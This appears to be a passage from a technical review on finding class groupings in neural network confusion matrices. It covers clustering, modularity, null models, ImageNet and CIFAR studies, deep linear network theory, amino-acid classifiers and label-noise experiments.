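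Hierarchical clustering starts with every class as its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until one remains. *Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) applies a typical version to a gesture classifier. It normalises the rows of the confusion matrix, averages the two directions of confusion for each pair of classes, subtracts the result from 1 to get a distance, and builds a tree. For the four-class matrix, this method joins cat to dog and car to truck at a distance of 0.86, then joins the two pairs at about 0.99.

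The tree also depends on how we measure the distance between groups, known as the linkage:

- Single linkage takes the distance between the closest members. It follows chains, and would join Jamaica to Russia through Cuba.
- Complete linkage takes the distance between the farthest members, so it tends to break chains up.
- Average linkage, which the gesture study used, takes the mean over all pairs of members.

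Single and complete linkage use only the order of the distances, so they give the same tree whether similarity falls exponentially with distance or as a Gaussian. Average linkage may give different trees in the two cases.

A tree can show nested groups but not overlapping ones. Alsallakh and colleagues clustered 2,622 celebrities using a face-recognition network's class scores, because its confusion matrix was too sparse. The algorithm divided the celebrities by gender first. This split in two a group of actors who appear mostly in black-and-white photographs. The algorithm also scattered people who usually wear glasses over many branches, even though the network treated them as similar. Fuzzy clustering, which lets a class belong to several groups, recovered the glasses wearers as a group.

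Multidimensional scaling, the method that psychologists used with Shepard's theory, avoids hard boundaries by giving each class a position on a map. A common measure of how badly the map fits the table is the stress,

*stress = √( Σ (d_ij − t_ij)² / Σ d_ij² )*

where *d_ij* is the distance on the map and *t_ij* is the target distance from the table. The non-metric version tries to match only the order of the dissimilarities, which makes the choice between an exponential and a Gaussian curve unimportant here too.

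The main risk is reading too much into the map. The four-class matrix gives roughly a rectangle, with the animals at one end and the vehicles at the other, but whether cat sits opposite car or truck depends on a few photographs. A flat map can also show groups where there are none. Ten equally dissimilar classes need nine dimensions to be equally far apart, so on a page some will appear closer together than others. High stress is a sign that this has happened.

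### Kang and Lin's class hierarchy

Kang and Lin designed an algorithm specifically for confusion matrices. Unlike ordinary hierarchical clustering, it can join more than two classes at once. It works as follows:

1. Normalise the rows and average the two directions to get a similarity for each pair.
2. Find the largest similarity between two different classes and multiply it by a chosen ratio *r*, usually 0.05 or 0.1. The result is a tolerance, *δ*.
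3. Mark a pair for merging if its similarity is above zero and, once *δ* is added, at least as large as every other similarity that involves either class.
4. Merge a set of classes into a new superclass if every pair in it has a mark.
5. Set the similarity between two superclasses to the average over their members, and repeat from step 2 until one tree remains. If the remaining trees have no similarity to each other, attach them all to the root.

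In Kang and Lin's example, with six classes numbered 0 to 5 and *r* = 0.1, the largest similarity is 0.11, so *δ* is 0.011. The similarities among classes 2, 3 and 4 are 0.075, 0.075 and 0.08, close enough for all three pairs to get a mark, so the algorithm merges the three classes. Class 0 has a similarity of 0.11 to class 1 and 0.105 to class 5, and both pairs get a mark. But the classifier never confuses 1 with 5, so classes 0, 1 and 5 can't all merge at once. If each class may have only one parent, 0 joins 1, and 5 joins them in the next round. If overlap is allowed, the algorithm creates both {0, 1} and {0, 5}. Allowing overlap partly solves the problem of the glasses wearers.

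A larger *r* gives a flatter tree. In the four-class matrix, the animals and vehicles stay apart for any *r* up to about 0.9. Above roughly 0.93, every pair gets a mark in the first round and the tree has no groups.

Kang and Lin tried the algorithm on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks, ResNet10 and WideResNet28, were 93.64% and 97.61% accurate. The resulting trees differed mainly in the position of frogs, which the first tree paired with birds and the second separated from the other animals. Both trees matched WordNet on the other eight classes.

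The algorithm also found sensible groups in speech and text. For a model that guesses a speaker's native language from recordings of their English, it grouped Hindi with Telugu, and Chinese with Japanese and Korean. Hindi and Telugu belong to unrelated language families, so their grouping probably reflects how English sounds in India rather than shared ancestry. For a model that identifies the language of a text, the tree separated English and German from French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian.

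Trees built from errors can be compared with trees built from a network's internal weights. Wan and colleagues had built a tree for WideResNet28 from the weights of its last layer. Kang and Lin found that it was identical to the tree they got from the errors of a different network, ResNet10. The tree from WideResNet28's own errors differed from the tree from its weights, mainly over frogs, so the network's errors and weights agreed fairly well but not perfectly.

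The disagreement might be due to chance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so WideResNet28 made only about 239 errors. If these were spread at random over the 45 pairs of classes, the average pair would have about five, but the most confused pair would typically have about 11 and the least confused only one. The algorithm would build a tree from those differences too. Kang and Lin judged their trees by how well they fitted existing knowledge, which gives some protection against noise, but we can't use it to check whether an unexpected branch is real.

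### Communities in a graph of errors

We can find groups of categories with the methods network scientists use for problems such as finding circles of friends in a list of who knows whom. We draw each class as a point and each type of error as an arrow from the true class to the wrong answer, weighted by how often the error happens. A group, or community, is a set of points with more arrows among them than we would expect by chance.

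Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, measure this with a quantity called modularity, which they adapted to arrows. It is the share of arrows that stay within groups minus the share we would expect by chance. For errors,

*Q = (1/m) Σ ( A_ij − out_i · in_j / m )*

where the sum covers all *i* and *j* in the same group. *A_ij* is the number of times the network labelled class *i* as *j*, *out_i* is the number of errors on images of class *i*, *in_j* is the number of times *j* was the wrong answer, and *m* is the total number of errors.

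In the four-class matrix, 35 of the 67 errors are on animals and 32 are on vehicles. The wrong answer is an animal in 32 of these errors and a vehicle in 35. The expected share of errors within groups is therefore (35 × 32 + 32 × 35) / 67², or 0.499. The actual share is 56/67, or 0.836, and the difference is the modularity, 0.34.

This calculation also shows why the diagonal, which holds the correct answers, must be left out. With it included, the modularity would be 0.47. But the second network from the introduction, which has the same accuracy and confuses animals only with vehicles, would score 0.33 even though its errors contain no such groups. Without the diagonal, that network scores −0.50.

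The expected counts partly correct for response bias. The earlier network defaults to "car" and makes 20 such errors on each of the other three classes. Averaging the two directions makes car the nearest neighbour of every other class. Under the modularity formula, however, the expected count in each of those cells is 20 × 60 / 60 = 20, which equals the observed count, so there is no excess.

To find groups, an algorithm searches for the division with the highest modularity. Leicht and Newman put the terms in brackets into a matrix, add its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), and compute the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Classes with positive entries form one group and those with negative entries form the other. In the four-class matrix, cat and dog have positive entries, and car and truck have negative ones. The algorithm then tries to improve the division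 by moving single classes between the groups, and splits each group further until no split raises the modularity.

They tested it on an artificial network of 32 points in which only the direction of the arrows separated two groups. The standard method, which ignores direction, could not find the groups, while their method found them with one point misplaced. Direction will matter less for many confusion matrices. Averaging the two directions in the four-class matrix first changes its modularity only from 0.337 to 0.336.

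The formula allows for a class to be confused with itself, which can't happen once we remove the diagonal, so it predicts too few errors between different classes. With ten classes and perfectly even errors, each wrong class receives a ninth of the errors on a given class, while the formula predicts a tenth. Every pair therefore looks slightly more easily confused than it is. The effect is large in a four-class table, where the three ways of dividing the classes into two pairs have an average modularity of −0.16, although we might expect chance to give zero.

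### Testing a grouping chosen in advance

Sometimes the question is whether errors follow a grouping that people already have in mind, such as natural and man-made things. Assortativity measures this. Fröhlich and colleagues first average the error rates in each block of the table, where a block holds all errors from one group to another. Dividing by the number of cells stops large groups from dominating. They then scale the blocks so that they sum to one, and compute

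*r = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)*

The observed share is the sum of the blocks on the diagonal. The expected share is the sum of each group's row total times its column total. This *r* is unrelated to Kang and Lin's ratio. An *r* of 1 means all errors stay within groups. For animals and vehicles in the four-class matrix, *r* is (0.836 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499), or 0.67. Fröhlich and colleagues call values between 0.25 and 0.7 moderate and values above 0.7 high.

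The share of errors expected to stay within a group by chance depends strongly on group size. Fröhlich and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 superclasses of five. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 4% would stay within a superclass. They also split the same classes into 70 natural and 30 man-made ones, where about 58% of errors would stay within a group by chance. A share of 60% would therefore be far above chance for the superclasses but only slightly above it for the two-way split.

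As a check, they assigned classes to groups at random while keeping the group sizes the same. Assortativity stayed close to zero at every layer and throughout training, though for two groups it was consistently slightly below zero. This simple test works for any measure. If the real grouping scores higher than nearly all of a thousand random ones, group sizes alone probably don't explain its score.

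This test is valid only if the grouping was chosen without looking at the errors. A grouping found by a search should be compared with the best grouping that the same search finds in random data. If the 67 errors in the four-class matrix were random, any particular division into pairs would keep about 22 of them within groups, but the best of the three divisions would keep about 26 on average. Ten classes can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so a search has far more opportunities to find a grouping that fits by luck.

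### How much structure does noise produce?

*Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* observes that all clustering procedures find clusters even in random data. When *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025) maximised modularity in several kinds of artificial network, the search returned at least two communities in every network of ten or more points, both before and after the links were shuffled.

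Groups found this way can look convincing even when the links are random. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral consider 200 points with each pair linked at random with a probability of 2%. An arbitrary division into seven groups would have about eight links inside each group, but a search typically finds a division with about 36. Their approximate formula puts the modularity of such a network at 0.54, well above the 0.3 that indicates meaningful groups under a rule of thumb cited by Fröhlich and colleagues.

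The problem is worse when the table of errors is sparse, as it is for an accurate network. If a network makes only ten errors, each between a different pair of classes, putting every pair in its own group gives a modularity of 0.9. Fröhlich and colleagues saw something similar late in one network's training, when modularity on the training images was high because almost no errors were left. Having many classes also makes the table sparse. Places365, a collection of scene photographs, has 365 classes and 36,500 validation images, so more than 70% of the error cells would be empty even if a network got every image wrong.

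A null model is a better standard than a fixed threshold. It describes what the errors would look like if the wrong answer depended only on how often the network gives each answer. To build one for a confusion matrix, we fill the error cells with the products of the row and column totals, keep the diagonal at zero, then rescale the rows and columns in turn until their totals match the real ones. This also fixes the flaw in the modularity formula. For the four-class matrix, the null model predicts 22.6 errors within the two groups, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. The actual number is 56, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

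To test groups found by a search, we can generate many random tables from the null model, run the whole procedure on each, and count how often the result scores as well as the one from the real table. A tree needs a test at every branch, which gives many chances for a false alarm. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) tests branches in sequence against simulated data and limits the chance of even one false alarm in the tree. The method was developed for data such as gene measurements, so using it on a confusion matrix would require a suitable null model.

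Groups can exist even when a test fails to find them. Zhang and Moore (2014), in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity*, compared two networks of 5,000 points with an average of three links per point. One had real communities, with a modularity of 0.333. The other was random, yet a search found a division with a higher modularity, 0.391. They also note that a network can have many very different divisions with almost the same modularity. They therefore combine many good divisions and assign each point to the group where it most often belongs. On random networks, their method correctly found a single group, while two popular alternatives found more groups as the networks grew.

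The bootstrap applies a similar idea to the test images. From each class, we draw as many images as it originally had, with replacement, then rebuild the matrix and repeat the analysis. Doing this a thousand times shows how much the result depends on the particular images. For the four-class matrix, the 95% interval for the modularity is roughly 0.25 to 0.43. We can also count how often two classes are in the same group, which is more informative than a single tree.

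But the bootstrap understates the uncertainty about errors that never occurred in the sample. The network called none of the 100 trucks a dog, so that cell is zero in every resampled table, as if the rate were known exactly. Even if the true rate were 3%, there would be no such errors in 100 images about one time in twenty. The difference between no trucks called dogs and two dogs called trucks is therefore no evidence of asymmetry.

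The last check is to divide the test images into two halves, find groups in each, and see whether they agree. *CHEAR* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for a system that recognises activities such as walking and climbing stairs from wearable sensors. It builds groups from one set of errors and keeps only those that also raise modularity in a separate validation set. Across eight datasets, the resulting hierarchy helped a language model rule out 76% of the possible activities while keeping the correct one 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the groups carry over to new data, although modularity is easy to raise here because the formula used sets the expected number of errors between classes too low.

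Halving the data makes rare confusions even less reliable. The four errors between cat and car would all land in the same half about one time in eight, so disagreement between the halves over such a pair means little. Agreement can also mislead, because a network that answers "car" too often will do so in both halves. The false neighbours this creates will look stable unless the null model has already removed them.

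## What groupings have the errors of trained networks shown?

In image classifiers, researchers most often find a division between natural things, such as animals and plants, and man-made things. They saw it in classifiers' errors before neural networks became the standard tool, and in neural networks it appears early in training. Finer groups also appear, but they match less closely with the hierarchies that people have written down.

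### Natural objects and artefacts

*What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2010) uses 9 million ImageNet photographs in 10,184 categories to test classifiers that are not neural networks. In the most accurate version, a fixed procedure counted how often each of 1,000 standard patch types appeared in a photograph and recorded roughly where. A separate classifier for each category then learned to tell it from all the others. Accuracy fell from 34% with 200 randomly chosen categories to 6.4% with the full set, where guessing would give about 0.01%.

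Deng and colleagues drew the confusion matrix for the 7,404 categories that have no subcategories, arranged in WordNet's order. The two clearest blocks roughly matched WordNet's "animals" and "artifacts", and smaller blocks were visible inside them. The matrix was also very noisy, and faint crisscrossing stripes showed that WordNet's order only partly matched the confusions. Deng and colleagues do not report what share of the errors fell inside the blocks.

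One study measured how the difficulty of classifying a set of categories relates to the distances between them in WordNet. It defined the distance between two categories as the height, in the WordNet tree, of the lowest category that contains both. Sets with a smaller average distance were harder to classify. For example, accuracy on 200 random categories was more than three times as high as on 134 kinds of fungus, even though the fungus set had fewer categories to choose from. The order of difficulty was the same for all four classification methods tested.

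These classifiers did not learn a representation that could group the categories. They described each photograph by patch counts that did not depend on the categories, and each category had its own classifier. The blocks must therefore reflect similarities that were already in the photographs, at least as the patch counts describe them. A neural network whose errors form the same blocks may have done little more than preserve those similarities.

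*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, which Bilal Alsallakh and four colleagues published in 2017, found that the errors of neural networks form nested blocks of similar classes. The team ran several publicly available networks, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, on the 50,000 validation images and ordered the classes in each confusion matrix by similarity. More than 98% of the errors consistently fell within two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artefacts, and most fell within smaller blocks inside these. The networks had been trained without the WordNet hierarchy.

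To judge the 98%, we need to know what share of errors would stay within two such blocks by chance. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) uses a manual grouping of the 1,000 classes into 11 superclasses. The six for animals, plants and food contain 461 classes, and the five for vehicles, devices and other objects contain 539. If the blocks had these sizes and errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 50% of errors would stay within a block.

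A baseline of 50% is too low because reordering the matrix involves searching for a division that keeps errors within the blocks, which would raise the figure even for random errors. AlexNet, an early image network that the team also studied, mislabels 42.6% of the validation images, or about 21,300. If that many errors were random, the best division of the classes into two equal halves would keep roughly 62% of them within the same half. The observed figure is far higher, so the search can't have produced the two blocks.

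*What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) reports a similar pattern with ten superclasses, but its evidence is indirect. It infers that most errors stay within a superclass from the results of two networks. One, trained to identify only the superclass, was right on 96.52% of images and labelled 0.08% of birds as cars. The other, trained to distinguish the 253 classes inside those superclasses, was right on 71.18%. If the second network confused superclasses as rarely as the first, about 88% of its errors would stay within a superclass. But the first network's training specifically penalised confusing superclasses, and the second's did not. Counting the second network's errors within and across superclasses would show whether the inference is correct.

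The errors match WordNet's groupings well at the level of animals and artefacts, but diverge from them further down. Alsallakh's team found that networks often confused classes from two groups of fruit that WordNet places in different branches. Deng and colleagues give the example of tuna, which WordNet lists as both a food and a fish, in distant parts of the tree. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) rejects WordNet distance as a way of grouping similar classes because visually similar classes are often far apart in WordNet and very different ones close together. Its own groups follow appearance as well as meaning, and one of them puts grasshoppers, crickets, cicadas and cockroaches with the beetles.

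### Evidence from inside the network

The 98% figure concerns errors alone, and Deng's results show that similar blocks can arise without any learned representation. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* therefore also looked for the groups in the activations of GoogLeNet, a deeper network than AlexNet. The team measured how strongly each neuron, or unit, in a layer responded to images from a group *G* and to all other images, and combined the two in a score:

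*R = (first quartile of responses to images in G) / (third quartile of responses to all other images)*

If *R* is above 1, three quarters of the group's images produce a stronger response than three quarters of the other images do. No neuron in an early layer responded selectively to wheeled vehicles, but some neurons in a later layer did.

These neurons match the class hierarchy only roughly. Some responded strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, apparently because they detected a pose that the two groups share. The team found no neuron that clearly separated devices from everything else. The features that distinguished a group were often shape, pose or background. Background mattered for fishes and geological formations, so a neuron that seems to respond to fish may be responding partly to water.

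A neuron's selectivity also doesn't show that the network relies on that neuron to choose a class. A stronger test would be to switch off the neurons that respond to vehicles and check whether the network then confuses vehicles with non-vehicles more often.

The team also used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a layer's activations to test what can be read from them. Probes on early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the network's output did, while separating similar classes required deeper layers. AlexNet, for instance, could tell dogs from everything else but often confused one breed with another. But for some visually simple classes, such as ping-pong balls, features from the middle of GoogLeNet gave higher accuracy than its output.

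In a further experiment, the team added branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers, which come first in the network, and trained each branch to sort the images into broad groups. The first branch had only three groups, and later ones had more. The team removed the branches after training, so the final network was no larger than before. Its error rate fell from 42.6% to 34.33%, and its five best guesses missed the right class for 13.02% of images, down from 19.6%.

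The team credits the hierarchy with the whole improvement, but the branches also gave the early layers a more direct training signal, which might have helped regardless of which groups were used. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen groups would separate the two explanations.

### How the groups form during training

When Alsallakh's team trained AlexNet, the blocks for natural objects and artefacts were already visible in the confusion matrix after one epoch (one pass through the training images). Subgroups appeared in the second epoch. By the end of training, the network made fewer errors, mostly within narrow groups. The early layers changed little after the second epoch, while the deeper ones took longer to settle. The team judged all this by eye, from the matrices and maps of the activations.

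Fröhlich and colleagues took more measurements of this process. They trained ResNet-50, another image network, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 until it was about 70% accurate. Every five epochs, they made a confusion matrix for each of four successive stages of the network. A hidden layer does not output a class, so they trained a linear probe on each stage's output and tabulated the probe's answers on images not used to train it.

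A probe's errors can differ from the network's. When Fröhlich and colleagues trained probes on the true labels, the probes measured how well a linear rule could separate the classes at that stage, and early in training they were more accurate than the network. For their main results, the researchers instead trained the probes on the network's answers, right or wrong, so that the probes learned to copy its mistakes. At the final stage, these probes were about as accurate as the network.

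The interpretation is less direct at earlier stages. If a probe confuses two classes there, a linear rule can't separate them from that stage's activations, but later layers may still separate them. For example, the confusion of flatfish with men was prominent in the probe for the second stage but weak in the probe for the last.

After one epoch, when the network was 3% accurate, it chose a few classes far more often than the rest, above all "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". When the researchers retrained it from the same starting weights with the images in a different order, it still overused "computer keyboard", but "road" and "bear" replaced "sea" and "possum". This response bias depends partly on the order of the training images, so errors this early in training are poor evidence of which classes the network represents as similar.

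By epoch 26, when accuracy was 55%, the errors formed recognisable groups, including people, trees, animals and objects. By the last epoch there were more groups and fewer confusions between them. In the final network, the groups were less refined at the early stages than at the last stage.

The first epochs of AlexNet and ResNet-50 are not comparable, so AlexNet's blocks after one epoch do not necessarily conflict with ResNet-50's overuse of a few answers. ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, and the researchers updated the weights after every 1,024, so one epoch gave it only about 49 updates. An epoch of ImageNet, which AlexNet was trained on, contains 24 times as many images. Despite overusing a few answers, ResNet-50 also made errors that separated natural from man-made classes fairly strongly after that first epoch.

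Fröhlich and colleagues measured this separation with assortativity, which equals 1 when all errors stay within groups. For natural and man-made classes, assortativity was moderate to high at every stage of the network. For CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses, it stayed low, although it rose during training and was higher at deeper stages. They also tried six groups they considered intuitive, such as land animals, water animals, people, and plants with fungi. These scored nearly as high as the two-way split, so the high score does not depend on having only two groups.

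Despite the low score for the superclasses, the errors could still fall into broader groups. CIFAR-100 divides mammals among several superclasses, including small mammals, medium-sized mammals and large carnivores. Suppose that the 20 superclasses formed four families of five, and that a network never confused classes from different families but confused all classes within a family equally. The assortativity would be 1 for the families but only about 0.12 for the superclasses.

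The same study includes a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. On CIFAR-100, its errors developed in a similar way. It over-predicted a few classes at the start of training, and later its errors formed groups with a recognisable meaning. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its errors also formed groups, such as one for animals and another for "creepy-crawlies".

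The transformer's hidden layers behaved differently. In ResNet-50, probes trained on the true labels became more accurate as training went on and then levelled off. In the transformer, the accuracy of probes on later layers continued to rise, while that of probes on early layers rose and then fell. Versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers all showed this decline. The finding that early layers separate the broad groups nearly as well as the output therefore comes from one family of networks and may not hold for others.

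### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, offer an explanation of why a network might separate animals from plants before it separates one animal from another. They analyse a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and the result by a second. A shallow network with a single matrix can compute anything this network can, but the two learn at different speeds.

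The network receives the name of an item and must predict its properties. Here is a small example with the four items that Saxe and colleagues use:

| Property | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

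Singular value decomposition splits such a table into independent patterns. Each pattern links a contrast among the items to a set of properties, and its singular value measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. The four patterns in this table are what all the items have in common, animals against plants, canary against salmon, and oak against rose.

We can find the singular values by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, shares two with the other member of its pair, and shares one with each item in the other pair. For animals against plants, we add the canary's counts for the animals and subtract those for the plants, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The singular value is the square root of this sum, about 1.73. For canary against salmon, we subtract the salmon's count from the canary's, which gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the square root is also 1. The broad distinction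 has the larger value because more of the table depends on it.

If a pattern starts with a small strength *ε*, Saxe and colleagues show that a deep network brings it to within *ε* of its final strength *s*, the singular value, in a time of about

*t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε)*

where *τ* is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. A shallow network takes *τ ln(s / ε)*, without the division by *s*. With *ε* = 0.01, the times are:

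| Pattern | Singular value | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| common to all | 2.65 | 2.1 *τ* | 5.6 *τ* |
| animals against plants | 1.73 | 3.0 *τ* | 5.2 *τ* |
| canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6 *τ* | 4.6 *τ* |
| oak against rose | 1 | 4.6 *τ* | 4.6 *τ* |

At time 2*τ*, the deep network has learned 86% of the distinction between animals and plants, but only 36% of the distinction between canary and salmon. The shallow network has learned about 86% of both. In the deep network's hidden layer, the canary is 1.6 times as far from the oak as from the salmon at that time, but 1.2 times as far by the end of training.

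This uneven progress produces errors that follow the categories. At time 2*τ*, the deep network's output for "can fly" is 0.64 for the canary, 0.28 for the salmon, and 0.03 for the oak and the rose. The correct value for the salmon is 0, and the output returns to 0 once the network has learned to distinguish the two animals. Until then, the network partly extends the canary's property to the salmon because it represents them as similar. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to young children's belief that worms have bones, and they show that a shallow network never goes through such a phase.

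Saxe and colleagues also analysed larger hierarchies, in which properties pass down a branching tree and occasionally change along the way. The broader distinctions again had the larger singular values and so were learned first, an order they describe as an inevitable consequence of training a deep network on data of this kind. How much earlier the network learns the broad distinctions can vary, though. If each item in the small table had ten properties of its own instead of one, the singular values would be 3.5 for animals against plants and 3.2 for canary against salmon, and the network would learn both at almost the same time. Saxe and colleagues show that the order can even reverse when categories at a lower level are strongly opposed, so that if one has a property, the next tends to lack it.

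Besides having nonlinear layers, an image classifier differs from this model in its inputs and outputs. The model's inputs are unrelated to one another, and the hierarchy is in the properties it must predict. An image classifier instead receives images that resemble one another and assigns them to a flat list of classes. This swaps the rows and columns of the table relating inputs to outputs, which leaves its singular values unchanged, so a deep linear network that starts from small weights would still learn the broad distinctions first. But a shallow one would now tend to do so too, because it learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect AlexNet's early blocks, but their appearance is not evidence that depth produced them.

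### Groups among amino acids

The networks described so far all classify photographs of familiar things, so we can easily recognise the groups and perhaps see more order than there is. Proteins are a useful comparison because biologists have independent measures of which of their building blocks are alike. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, which differ in a part called the side chain. Torng and Altman (2017), in *3D deep convolutional neural networks for amino acid environment similarity analysis*, removed one side chain at a time from known protein structures and trained a network to name the missing amino acid from the positions of the surrounding carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and sulphur atoms.

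A network trained to identify an amino acid from its surroundings in a protein was given 722,000 training examples and tested on 36,000, with no protein family in both sets. It was right on 42.5% of the test examples, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Errors in this task have a plausible physical explanation, since the surroundings of one amino acid might well have suited another.

Torng and Altman clustered the rows of the confusion matrix and found six groups, most of which chemists would recognise. Phenylalanine, tryptophan and tyrosine, which all contain a ring of atoms and tend to avoid water, formed one group. Valine and isoleucine formed another, and leucine and methionine a third. A large, loose group contained alanine and the polar amino acids, whose electric charge is unevenly distributed. Many classifications put alanine with valine and leucine, but the network more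 often confused it with serine and threonine, probably because all three are small.

Glycine and cysteine did not join any of these groups. Torng and Altman attribute this to their distinctive chemistry, but the clustering method may also have contributed. It compared whole rows of the confusion matrix, including the diagonal, which tends to isolate classes with many correct answers, and these two amino acids were among the three that the network identified best.

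The groups also depended on how the classifier represented the atoms. Torng and Altman trained a second classifier on 480 expert-designed measurements, such as charge and atom type at different distances. It was right on 23.7% of the test examples, and its errors showed only two broad groups, one polar and one that avoids water. Both classifiers learned from the same proteins, so the finer groups can't come from the data alone. The first network extracted something that the expert measurements missed. But the classifiers also differed in accuracy, so it's hard to say how much of the difference in grouping has another cause.

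The amino acid groups are less clear when we count errors, because most errors crossed the textbook groups, whereas 98% of the ImageNet errors stayed within the two blocks. When Torng and Altman also counted an answer as correct if it fell in the same textbook group as the true amino acid, the network's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.3%, so about 26% of its errors stayed within a group. The figure was 22% for the classifier with expert measurements. If the groups had three or four members each, evenly spread errors would give between 11% and 16%.

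A comparison with evolution gives stronger support. Biologists have tables that score how readily one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. Torng and Altman built a similar table from the network's confusion matrix by comparing the amino acids' rows and columns. Its correlation with BLOSUM62, a standard table, was 0.82, compared with 0.87 between BLOSUM62 and PAM250, another standard table. The network was given no data on evolution, so this agreement is harder to dismiss than groups that merely look sensible.

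They then used the tables to predict which of 40 mutations in a protein called T4 lysozyme would make it less stable. They had kept this protein and its relatives out of the network's training. One prediction method, which used only the score for the original amino acid and its replacement, was right on about 29 of the 40 mutations with the network's table and 19 with BLOSUM62. Another method was right on 27 with the network's table and 23 with BLOSUM62. The sample is too small to establish the size of the advantage, but the network's errors seem to contain information about proteins that is useful for more than naming a missing amino acid.

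## Can errors be provoked to test what a network has learned?

Torng and Altman, like most researchers who study confusions, tabulated errors that their networks happened to make. Such errors usually have several possible causes that occur together, like fur and sofas in photographs of cats and dogs. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing, such as the colours in a photograph or the labels of one class, and keeping everything else the same. They can also predict which errors should appear, and the prediction can fail. Miller and Nicely did this when they rewrote English passages with only five consonants.

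One weakness of these tests is that a change can do more than the researcher intended. Removing colour, for example, also makes a photograph unlike most of those the network was trained on, and changing the labels can alter what the network learns.

### Mislabelled cats

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, planted errors in one class and checked where they reappeared. They replaced the ten class names of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with two labels, "animal" and "object", then labelled a random 30% of the cats as objects. This affected about 1,500 images, or 3% of the training set. They trained a WideResNet until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. Nothing sets the mislabelled cats apart from the others, but *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) had shown that standard image networks can memorise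 even completely random labels.

The network called roughly 30% of the test cats objects, while the other animals were largely unaffected. It had never received the label "cat". If it had treated all six kinds of animal alike, it would have called about 5% of each kind objects. If it had learned to ignore the wrong labels, it would have called nearly every animal an animal. That would have been the best policy even for cats, since 70% of the training cats were still labeled "animal".

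The errors here were confined to cats, so the network must have been able to tell cats from dogs, horses and the rest. When a network trained on correct labels often calls cats dogs, we instead suspect that it has trouble telling them apart.

In a second experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal labeled each training image 0 or 1, with a different chance of a 1 for each of the ten classes, from zero for the first to 90% for the last. On test images, the share of 1s in the network's answers for each class again followed the share in that class's training labels. The network's answers therefore distinguished the ten classes even though it was trained with only two labels.

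*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) had already described a related effect, in which a network trained on noisy labels has a large error on new data but still generalises "in distribution". The cat experiment is new in that the class with the noise has no label of its own.

### Distinguishable features

The errors can't stay within just any set of images. If Nakkiran and Bansal had mislabelled the animals with odd file numbers, no network could have confined its errors to such animals in the test set. They therefore define a distinguishable feature, which is a way of dividing the inputs into groups that a given kind of model can learn. To check whether a division *L* qualifies:

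1. Label *n* training inputs by their group under *L*.
2. Train a model of the same kind, in the same way, on these labels.
3. Test it on new inputs. The division is distinguishable, up to an error of *ε*, if the model names the right group with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*.

The ten CIFAR-10 classes are a distinguishable feature for the WideResNet, with an *ε* of about 0.04, because its error rate is about 4% when it trains on the correct classes. The presence of grass in a photograph might be another, although none of the labels is for grass.

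Nakkiran and Bansal's feature calibration conjecture concerns models that fit their training labels exactly. It holds that for such a model *f* and every distinguishable feature *L*,

*(L(x), f(x)) ≈_ε (L(x), y)*

The left side is the distribution of groups and answers when the model classifies new inputs. The right side is the distribution of groups and labels in the data that the training set came from, including any wrong labels. The sign *≈_ε* means that the probability of any event differs by at most *ε* between the two distributions.

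The conjecture requires less than the cat experiment showed. Cats with the label "object" make up 3% of the data, so a network that classified no cats as objects would differ from the labels by 0.03, which is within the 0.04 that the conjecture allows for the ten classes. Dividing the data into only cats and everything else should give a smaller *ε*. If it were 0.015, the conjecture would allow the network to classify anywhere from 15% to 45% of cats as objects.

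### Further tests of the conjecture

Nakkiran and Bansal also mislabelled one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as another with probability *p*, which they varied from 0 to 1. The share of test images misclassified in the same way rose roughly in line with *p*. A classifier that always chose the more likely label would switch from never making this error to always making it once *p* passed a half.

Next, they generated a confusion matrix at random and used it to relabel the training images. Images in each class had a 50% chance of keeping their own label and chances of 30% and 20% of receiving one of two others. The network's confusion matrix on test images closely matched the random one, including the empty cells. Wrong labels can therefore create confusion groups between classes that look nothing alike. If the random matrix relabeled 30% of frogs as trucks and 20% of trucks as frogs, the similarity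 formula would give 0.49, nearly three times the value for cat and dog in the four-class matrix.

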